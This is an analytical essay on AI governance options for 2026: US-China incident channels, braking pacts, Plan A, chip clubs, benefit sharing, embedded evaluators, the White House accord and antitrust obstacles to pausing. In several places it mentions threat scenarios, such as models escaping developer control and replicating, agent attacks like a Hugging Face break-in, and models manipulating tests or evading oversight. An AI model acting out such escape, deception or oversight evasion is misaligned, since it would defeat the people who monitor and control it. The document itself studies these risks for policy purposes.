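A universal treaty needs the consent of nearly every government, and the technology to verify compliance is still a year or more away. Smaller arrangements need less consent and less verification. The United States and China could agree on a few dangerous issues, a group of countries could reserve some advantages for those that follow its rules, or the leaders in AI could promise everyone a share of the income from it. Each would weaken a different premise of the argument, but each also gives someone a reason to refuse.

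### What an incident channel needs

The narrowest deal is a promise to warn each other when something goes wrong. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed this to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026, and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Keeping them separate was sensible, since a warning system that depended on a chip settlement might never start. Days later, the two presidents agreed to an alert channel without defining an incident. The governments were still working out the definition in mid-November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026).

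Two Cold War agreements suggest what AI governance is missing. The first is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, Washington had needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The hotline carried written messages so that nobody had to rely on a hurried interpreter, and operators at both ends tested it day and night. In the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, President Johnson used it to explain that American warplanes flying towards the fighting were going to help an American ship under attack.

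The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 because their warships kept harassing and sometimes hitting one another. It specified which manoeuvres captains should avoid and which signals they should use, and naval officers from both sides met every year to review recent incidents. Encounters between the two navies became less dangerous, although the agreement did not limit the size of either.

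An AI channel could borrow the hotline's speed and the naval agreement's precision. It would need triggers that staff can recognise before they know the cause, named officials who must answer, and deadlines. These are possible terms for a first version:

| Event | First message | What the message should say |
|---|---|---|
| A model is running outside its developer's control | Within 6 hours | How to recognise it and which systems it can reach |
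| Someone has stolen a highly capable model | Within 24 hours | What it can do and how to defend against it |
| An AI agent has broken into systems in the other country | As soon as its owner knows | Whether anyone ordered the attack, and how to stop it |

Some officials already receive much of this information. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that California requires developers to report stolen model weights and loss of control, and that China's frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents. But a report to a California regulator does not automatically reach the US federal government, let alone the Chinese government.

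New York's 72-hour deadline is reasonable for a domestic regulator but would be too slow for some emergencies. If an escaped model doubled the number of computers it runs on every six hours, starting from one, it would be running on 4,096 computers by the time a 72-hour warning arrived, compared with two if the warning came after six hours.

A channel also fails if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular talks because they might make such refusals less likely. A yearly review like the navies' would also give officials a reason to get to know one another before an emergency.

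The channel addresses part of the fourth premise, the dangers that everyone shares, but not the incentive to race. Few people have a strong reason to refuse it. Companies may fear embarrassment, and a government might hesitate to describe a weakness that its rival could exploit. Each side may also suspect the other of passing off a deliberate attack as an accident. Washington mainly worries that talks will grow into something larger. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A two-country channel is unlikely to provoke a rival bloc, but other countries that an escaped model could reach would want the same warning.

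### Safer without being slower

In University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that cooperation can go somewhat further. They think the United States can gain from working with China on safety without trusting it, sharing its best models or slowing down. Both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through shared software and supply chains. Disclosure is the difficult part, because reporting a failure makes everyone safer but harms the company that reports it.

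This is probably the easiest kind of cooperation to persuade Washington to accept, but it can also lead countries to race when they would otherwise have held back. In the RAND example used earlier, joint restraint is worth 6 to each country. A joint race is worth 3 to each if the shared danger lowers each payoff by 3, and 5 if it lowers each by 1. If safety cooperation cuts the danger from 3 to 1, two countries that were going to race anyway gain 2 each. But the lower danger also turns a trust game into a prisoner's dilemma, so two countries that would have held back now race and lose 1 each.

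On these numbers, safety cooperation is worthwhile unless the chance of joint restraint without it is above two-thirds. Nothing suggests that the chance is close to that high today. The calculation would change if the two governments came close to a deal on pacing. It also leaves out the risk to everyone else.

### Agreeing when to brake

Wagman wants the two powers to agree on ways to slow AI development as well as on warnings. She doesn't expect them to settle their differences over censorship, surveillance or military AI, so her pact would cover only catastrophic risks: AI that copies itself, speeds up the development of its successors, evades oversight or makes severe biological or cyber attacks possible. Specified work would slow or stop when agreed signs appeared, but the pact would set no permanent limit on the pace of development. The signs she suggests include a jump in computing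 power or AI-run research, models that get better at manipulating their tests, and methods that make it harder for people to see what AI agents are doing.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a similar idea, early-warning thresholds that developers would reach before a red line. How early the warning must come depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete a task that takes a person 160 hours, and governments need four months to confirm a warning and stop the work. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every 5.5 months, as in Mozilla's analysis, the threshold has to be set at about 97 hours. If it doubles every month, the threshold has to be set at 10 hours, which would stop a lot of harmless work.

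The United States and China would also have to decide which country must pause when a warning sign appears. If only the country that shows the sign must pause, the leader would stop first and the follower would catch up, so Washington has reason to refuse. If both must pause at once, the leader keeps its lead, and Beijing would probably see the pause as another attempt to hold China back. They might compromise by letting the follower continue under inspection until it reaches the leader's level, but the leader would then have to accept losing its lead.

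Wagman bases her model for making brakes enforceable on the Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group she chaired. Governments in the task force check one another's laws against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky. In an earlier article, Wagman (2026) urged governments to call on people who have coordinated rivals that do not trust each other. The task force shows that governments can submit to one another's reviews without a treaty. But its penalties work best on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them, and neither the United States nor China depends on others in that way in AI.

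The pact would address the third premise by giving each side a reason to expect the other to stop. It would also cover only the two leaders' most dangerous work, so no one would lose access to anything they now have.

### Plan A

A much fuller bargain is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the scheme works roughly as follows:

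1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate nearly all the existing ones.
2. They move these chips into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
3. Companies keep training and selling AI, but under a ceiling on its capabilities that both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems for safety research.
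5. They allow superintelligence only when they are confident they can control it, in the scenario around 2040.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would end the training of new frontier models, whereas Plan A assumes that AI would transform the economy even during the slowdown. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, explains that companies would publish how they train their models, which would let outsiders spot dangerous methods and let other countries catch up. America would give up its lead in algorithms in exchange for keeping some of its lead in compute.

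Each country would also give the other the means to destroy the data centres it built after the deal. American data centres might be built in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that an attack would kill few people and be less likely to start a war. Chips might also be designed to stop working without regular permission from the rival. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since signing it.

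They would need such an arrangement because computing power accumulates while the software is held back. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion that followed would therefore be about 25 times as fast as it would have been without the deal. By 2040 it would be about 600 times as fast, and something that would have taken a year could take a day.

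Forethought doubts that the victim of a breach would carry out the threat. In the scenario's figures for 2040, China has a little over half as much compute as the United States. If each destroyed the other's new data centres, both would fall back on older chips in storage, and China would have only a tenth as much compute as the United States. Punishing an American breach would therefore leave China further behind and wreck much of its own economy. Forethought would rather hold back the construction of chips and data centres and let software improve slowly, at least at first. That would leave less to destroy, but it may make AI harder to oversee, and software improvements leak to secret projects more easily than chips do.

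Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one scene, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release, American regulators want to ban the method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better procedure and that muddling through with inspections would still improve on the present. The second point is fair, but a government is unlikely to make its economy vulnerable to a rival before it knows how the two would settle ordinary disagreements.

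Plan A would undermine the third premise through inspection and the threat of destruction, and the second by letting others catch up. Kokotajlo concedes that Chinese leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and may think waiting favors them, in which case they would refuse. They might reconsider if they came to believe that superintelligence was a few years away and that America would build it first. Americans would object to publishing their methods, and Forethought worries that China would be better placed to win the race if the deal broke down.

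The scheme also gives other countries little say. They would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of its wealth. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion a nice gesture, on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI. In the scenario, though, countries outside the two powers hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040. With that much compute and no real vote, they would be obvious candidates to form a rival bloc.

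The project estimates a 5 to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. This order seems better because a domestic law doesn't need China's consent and Chinese developers learn much of what they know from American ones.

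### How a club works

A club reverses the usual problem with international agreements, that outsiders benefit without contributing. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) illustrates this problem with ten equal countries that share a climate. Each pays the full cost of its own emissions cuts but receives a tenth of the benefit, so each makes only a tenth of the cuts that would be best for all. Two countries that act together count the benefit to both and cut twice as much. A larger group would cut more, but then each member could save money by leaving while the others kept cutting. In the model, only groups of two or three are stable.

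Nordhaus proposes that the members of a climate agreement adopt a minimum carbon price and penalize outsiders with a uniform tariff on imports from them. He calculates that a fairly low tariff would get most countries to join if the carbon price were no more than about $50 a ton.

Frontier AI is in two respects an easier case than climate. The United States and China build nearly all of it, so a stable group of two could be enough, whereas two countries can do little about the world's emissions. Members of an AI agreement can also refuse outsiders chips, cloud computing and access to markets, but members of a climate agreement can't exclude anyone from the benefits of a cooler climate.

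O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, builds a club out of these benefits. Its members, led by the United States and its democratic allies, would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards.
- They would share its benefits, especially with poorer countries.
- They would keep dangerous AI from outsiders, through controls on chips and cloud computing and better protection of models.

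International experts and other members would check each country's rules, and a country that failed the check could lose its access to chips. O'Keefe's plan relies on the United States and its allies contributing more than 90% of the value in the chip supply chain. Unlike today's export controls, the plan would give most outside countries a way to join. The Biden administration's 2025 chip rule also sorted countries into groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but a country could not join that set simply by regulating AI well.

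Access to chips can attract members to an agreement. Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the American-led supply-chain framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026, according to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). The framework sets no limits on frontier AI, so it is weaker evidence that countries would accept safety rules in return for chips.

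The appeal of joining the club also depends on what outsiders can get elsewhere. Suppose a country values the club's chips at 10 and the burden of its safety rules at 3. With no other supplier, the country gains 7 by joining. If China offers chips worth 6 with no rules attached, joining is better by only 1. If China's chips improve to a value of 8, staying out is better, and the club would have to offer more or require less to attract the country.

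This is why it matters so much whether China could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could. A club without China would weaken the third premise only among its own members, most of which are not racing anyway. It would also give China customers for its chips who shared its grievance against the club. China already has AI partnerships with 28 countries, and Brookings says it wants to build an alternative set of institutions. A club that China could join on published terms would be less likely to split the world, but many in Washington would refuse to sell China the best chips on any terms. American companies would also have reason to refuse rules that bound them before China joined.

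### What middle powers can do together

Countries such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are too small to lead in AI alone, and some of their leaders want to act together. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, called on like-minded countries to build and own AI without the United States and China, ThePrint (2026) reported. Taipei Times (2025) carried a proposal for such countries to pool energy, computing power, data and skilled people. The proposal cites Europe's pooling of capital in the 1970s, when several governments backed Airbus against American aircraft makers.

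Even as a group, middle powers would struggle to match American spending on AI. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. If ten countries each put in $5 billion a year, their total would be about 7% of that. Brookings advises middle powers to concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where control and reliability matter more than price. That would protect their hospitals and power grids from a foreign supplier's decisions, but it wouldn't put them at the frontier of AI development.

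Their leverage comes from supplying what the leading AI powers need. Chatham House recommends that a country specialise until it becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain, and Bennett School (2026) points out that whoever controls ASML's chipmaking machines could cut any country off from advanced chips. Gulf states have capital and energy for data centres, and the United States wants both. CNAS (2025) recommends partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop them from overtaking the United States in compute.

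It is hard for one country to use this kind of leverage alone. The Netherlands gave way when the United States pressed it over sales to China. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan set common conditions, the United States could not replace them all quickly. They could demand guaranteed access to the best models, which would weaken the second premise by making any lead less exclusive, or ask both leaders to accept inspections, which would affect the third. But these countries, which have the most leverage, also have the most to fear from using it, because all four depend on the United States for all or much of their security.

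A coalition that built its own frontier models would make the leaders less dominant and add a competitor to the race. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, going from two bitterly hostile teams to three raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. A coalition that used its position to demand common rules would avoid this added risk.

### Shares in the winner's gains

Benefit sharing directly addresses the second premise, the belief that one side's victory is everyone else's loss. In RAND's model, restraint becomes easier as the gap between first and second place narrows. In the earlier example, first place is worth 10 and second place 2. If each country owned a share of what the other gets, that gap would shrink.

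| Share each owns of the other's prize | Worth of first place | Worth of second place | Shared danger above which restraint can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Sharing a modest part of the benefits slightly weakens the incentive to race, and splitting them equally removes it. The benefits may also be so large that a small share is enough for most purposes. If AI made the world economy a hundred times as big, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. That would satisfy a government that cares about its people's welfare, but not one that cares about its rank among states.

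Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) suggests a way to create such shares. Private companies would build AGI under the laws of a responsible host country, and investors and governments around the world could buy stock in them. Foreigners with a stake in the leading company would have less reason to sabotage it or start a competitor. The idea relies on existing company law and stock markets, so it could begin much sooner than a jointly owned laboratory.

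It would work least well between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI and reviews Chinese purchases of sensitive American companies, and neither government would welcome its rival as a large shareholder. Stock also pays dividends without giving foreigners control over an army or a model. And a country that gained a decisive lead could stop paying. If a government thinks there is an even chance of that, a 25% share is worth half as much to it, and the threshold in the table is 1.5 instead of 1. The promise is therefore less believable when the winner's advantage is large than when it is moderate, even though rivals need it more.

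Open investment would also reward those who already have money to invest. O'Keefe's benefit sharing is meant for the countries this would leave out. They could receive cheap access to models, computing capacity, training, help in adapting AI to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe wants the recipients to help design the scheme, because many think the nuclear agency's programmes for sharing technology have fallen short. The governments and shareholders who would pay for it have an obvious reason to refuse. The recipient countries aren't racing, so helping them does little to slow the leaders directly, but it gives them a reason to support common rules rather than join a bloc that opposes those rules.

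O'Keefe warns that a country given chips or model weights could leave the agreement and keep them, which is a reason to offer access to models that run in members' data centres instead. The receiving government may prefer to have the chips or weights, since whoever runs the data centre can cut off its access. Chinese companies already offer capable models that anyone can download and keep. To compete with them, a club would have to guarantee access for a fixed number of years and let an outside body decide whether a member had broken the rules badly enough to lose it.

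## What companies and civil society can contribute

Treaties, clubs and benefit-sharing schemes are mostly deals among governments, but companies build frontier AI and have most of the knowledge about it. A government that wants to limit the most dangerous work has to learn from them which work that is, but it can't rely on their answer alone, because the answer affects their profits.

Until recently, outside testers usually saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger depended on what OpenAI's models could do inside the company and how well OpenAI was watching them, and an official who receives only the finished model learns little about either.

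Companies control the evidence about themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions about risk but disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is sensible in a race, but a company could also use it to hide a great deal. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence could check whether the redactions were justified, which the public cannot do.

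Even an honest company counts mainly its own losses from a disaster, so it will accept more risk than the public would. OpenAI agrees in principle that companies should not decide alone. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* says democratic governments must set the rules and no single laboratory should choose the pace of AI progress.

### What the companies' employees asked for

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that its capabilities could then outpace human understanding and control. The list of signatories had 1,134 entries that day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It had 1,224 by July 29, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and the Institute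 for Progress later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, but xAI did not.

The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. As Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, it does not ask any company to slow down now. It also does not specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long one should last or who should decide.

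Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement was far too soft. He complained that phrases such as "may need" understate the danger, and that talk of security measures makes superintelligence sound like an ordinary engineering problem. Mowshowitz replied that the mild wording made so many signatures possible, because people could sign even if they disagreed about how large the danger was or whether anyone should act on it yet.

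The signatories were a small minority of their colleagues. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted by Mowshowitz that used staff numbers from LinkedIn. The LinkedIn numbers probably include many people who do not work on frontier models, and senior researchers signed at a much higher rate. The statement is therefore decent evidence that many of the people closest to the work want the option of joint restraint, but weaker evidence of what their employers would give up to get it.

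### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spent it on safety.

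His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators: outsiders with the access of employees check each company's safety practices | Each company | Limited assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Coordination among companies in democracies on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies, with their governments' permission | A voluntary accord on internal controls, and no limit on the rate |
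| Global coordination, including with authoritarian governments | Governments | A US-China dialogue and incident channel, and no limits |

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, though Amodei asked governments to require the same of its competitors. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed with him within hours. Agreeing required little of them at that point. The first step is the only one a company can take alone, so whether they take it is the best test of how serious they were.

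### Outsiders inside the laboratories

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators work in an AI company's offices, with access to the same systems, documents and staff as employees who do similar risk assessments. They would check whether the company monitors its AI agents properly, whether the agents can get around their restrictions, and whether training has taught them to deceive. The evaluators would work there continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. If the company ignored a serious problem, they would take it to the board and, if that failed, to the government.

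The assessments so far have been much smaller:

| Assessment | Size | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | One person for three weeks | Covered part of the monitoring of internal agents |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Six days on site | Evaluators could not query the model involved in the incident |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months | Restricted contact with staff |
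| Transluce at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six weeks | Covers OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Even the smallest was useful. The one METR employee at Anthropic found several weaknesses in its monitoring that nobody had known about.

In September, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published the areas it wanted assessors to test and the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had narrow assignments and could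 not read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. This is reasonable for a pilot, but the restriction on access to staff matters because the warning signs before the July incident did not reach the people who needed them. Assessors discover that kind of failure by talking to employees whom management did not choose.

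The publication rules are somewhat better. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of Apollo's work as essential.

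Assessors also have to stay independent of companies that might hire or buy them. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's assignment, mostly to help OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, and Charnock and colleagues add nuclear power and meat production. Inspectors in those industries usually work for the government or have its authority, so a bank cannot dismiss its examiner over a critical report. AI companies, by contrast, invited their current evaluators and can choose not to invite them back.

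### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

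The accord had no timetable until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed, by December 31, 2026, to form a safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

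If the companies keep to these dates, all six will have outside auditors, including those that had shown less interest in them. But each company will write its own standards, so a company with weak standards could still pass its audit. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development. Amodei's second step is meant to do that.

### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging". The obstacle in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts usually weigh such an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the reason, including deals between competitors to limit output.

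If three companies agreed to release nothing new for six months, they would look from outside much like a cartel that cared only about profit, because the agreement could keep prices high. Roodman and Bye estimated that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 13-fold a year. If the agreement stopped that fall, customers would be paying about 3.6 times as much at the end of the six months as they would have under competition.

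The companies could reply that they had paused for safety, but a similar defence has failed before. An American engineering association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the danger could be catastrophic. But the companies would still risk years of litigation, damages of three times the actual loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

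The risk varies with the design. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work on a type of model once tests find a dangerous capability in it. Felstead assesses the legal danger of the first three and of a legal duty like the fourth:

| Who decides on the pause | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| Each developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
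| The developers, by a joint agreement | High |
| A single auditor, whom each developer hires separately | Lower, but one company's failed test still holds back the others |
| A law that requires testing and pausing | Largely disappears |

A pause will hold only if companies make firm commitments, give each other notice, check compliance and penalize violations, but these same measures would help to prove an illegal agreement.

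Governments could reduce the problem without suspending competition law. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. On February 23, 2026, they asked for comments on possible new guidelines, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). These could specify when the agencies would weigh the benefits of a safety agreement instead of condemning it outright. CEI, a free-market think tank, wants them to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. This would also help with modest cooperation. Just Security reports that the law is so unclear that company lawyers do not let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security.

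Guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, though, and American permission would not bind the European Union, which has its own ban on cartels. Congress could give more certainty with a narrow antitrust exemption. It might cover only training above a set size, require a government official at every meeting, forbid discussion of prices and customers, and expire after two years. A law ordering every developer to pause under stated conditions would be legally simpler, because developers who paused to obey it would not be conspiring.

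Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". They are right that companies could use a broad exemption to fix prices or keep out newcomers, and Felstead doesn't want a broad one either. But competition law would be an obstacle to a binding pause even if every company behind the request had selfish motives, so it would be better to address the suspicion by attaching strict conditions to the exemption.

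### What became of earlier pledges

Others had made similar promises before the six companies signed the White House accord. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 worked better because the companies wrote their own terms. Most of the large American developers published the promised safety plans by about the deadline, the Paris summit of February 2025, but several other signers did not. The companies also promised to hold back models that were too risky, but that promise has since become much weaker because Anthropic and OpenAI now make some of their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

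No one was responsible for judging whether companies kept the Seoul commitments. In 2025, a group of 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking them by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information about it. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and the matter ended there. Critics had a useful text to cite, but no body existed to hear their complaint.

Pledges to use outside testers have similar gaps. Charnock and colleagues quote safety frameworks in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible". The Paris Call contains the same kind of escape clause.

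### Whether the companies mean it

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed slowing down. Trent calls pacing a "moat", a barrier that protects a business from new competitors.

Whether a limit on AI development preserves the leader's advantage depends on its form. Suppose capability can be scored, and the leader is at 100 while a follower is at 90. If each company may improve by no more than 10 points a year, the leader can stay 10 points ahead. If both must instead stay below a ceiling of 105, the follower can catch up. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which sounds more like a limit on the rate of improvement. Critics could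 fairly ask Anthropic whether it would accept a ceiling.

Rules also cost small companies more relative to their size. A yearly audit that costs $10 million takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million. Exempting companies below a certain size, as New York's law does, solves most of this problem. Keeping the rules secret is harder to justify. In August 2026 the White House agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies on a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, and decided not to publish it. Smaller developers, who had not helped to write the terms and could not read them, were unhappy about this, as the title of Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) indicates.

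Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and anyone with enough chips can train the model further. A pacing agreement among American companies would also leave out the Chinese company Moonshot, which could use the slowdown to catch up.

But a developer needs many chips to train a frontier model, even if it later gives the model away. Regulators can therefore apply the rule to the training run, when the developer is still easy to identify, instead of trying to control copies after release. This works for any developer within the regulator's jurisdiction, and Moonshot's regulator is the Chinese government. The objection is therefore a strong argument against treating Amodei's second step as sufficient, but it gives no reason to exempt open-weight developers from that step.

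A more cynical reading is that companies ask for rules because they don't expect to get any. Suppose a rule would cost a company $2 billion, and the reputational benefit of publicly supporting it is worth $100 million. Support is profitable as long as it raises the rule's chance of passing by less than 5 percentage points. A company might also support regulation in general but fight over the details. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for a federal law was far more specific about overriding state laws than about danger thresholds, testing methods or who would do the testing.

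The companies have given some evidence against the cynical reading. Anthropic gave METR access before any law required it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to hire independent evaluators and publish regular risk reports, and would override state laws only on the safety functions that a federal law covers. Amodei followed his September essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation. Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That condition is unlikely to be met soon, so the offer commits Anthropic to little for now. A better test will come when Congress considers a bill that would delay one of these companies' products.

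### What civil society is for

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as charities, trade unions, universities and campaigns. Although they cannot withhold chips or fine anyone, they can exert influence by putting issues on the agenda, monitoring whether others keep their promises, and speaking for people who have no say in decisions. In frontier AI, those people include the customers of a company that an escaped model breaks into, and almost everyone in countries without a frontier developer.

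The campaign against landmines did all of these things well. Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. UN talks, which worked by consensus, produced only weak limits in 1996. Canada then invited governments to sign a complete ban outside the UN process. Campaigners helped persuade governments to take part, and people injured by mines spoke to delegates directly. In December 1997, 122 states signed. The treaty has no standing body of inspectors, so the campaign set up a network of researchers, who have published a yearly report on compliance since 1999.

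The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty. It was still worth having, because a ban in Mozambique saves lives there whatever the United States does. But a limit on frontier AI that left out the United States and China would restrain almost none of its developers. The treaty has also proved fragile where members feel threatened. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia moved to withdraw. The landmine campaign is therefore a good model for banning particular uses of AI, which many countries could do at home, but a poor one for limiting the race between the United States and China.

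The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, was mainly a test of campaigners' power to set an agenda. It drew more than 100,000 signatures from people with very different politics, but no government with a frontier developer has adopted the ban it called for. *Pacing the Frontier*, published nine months later, asked for much less and won the endorsement of leading companies, which the earlier statement did not. The earlier statement may have helped by making the later one look moderate, but the Hugging Face incident, which happened between the two, probably helped more. Campaigners still ask for more than the companies do. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

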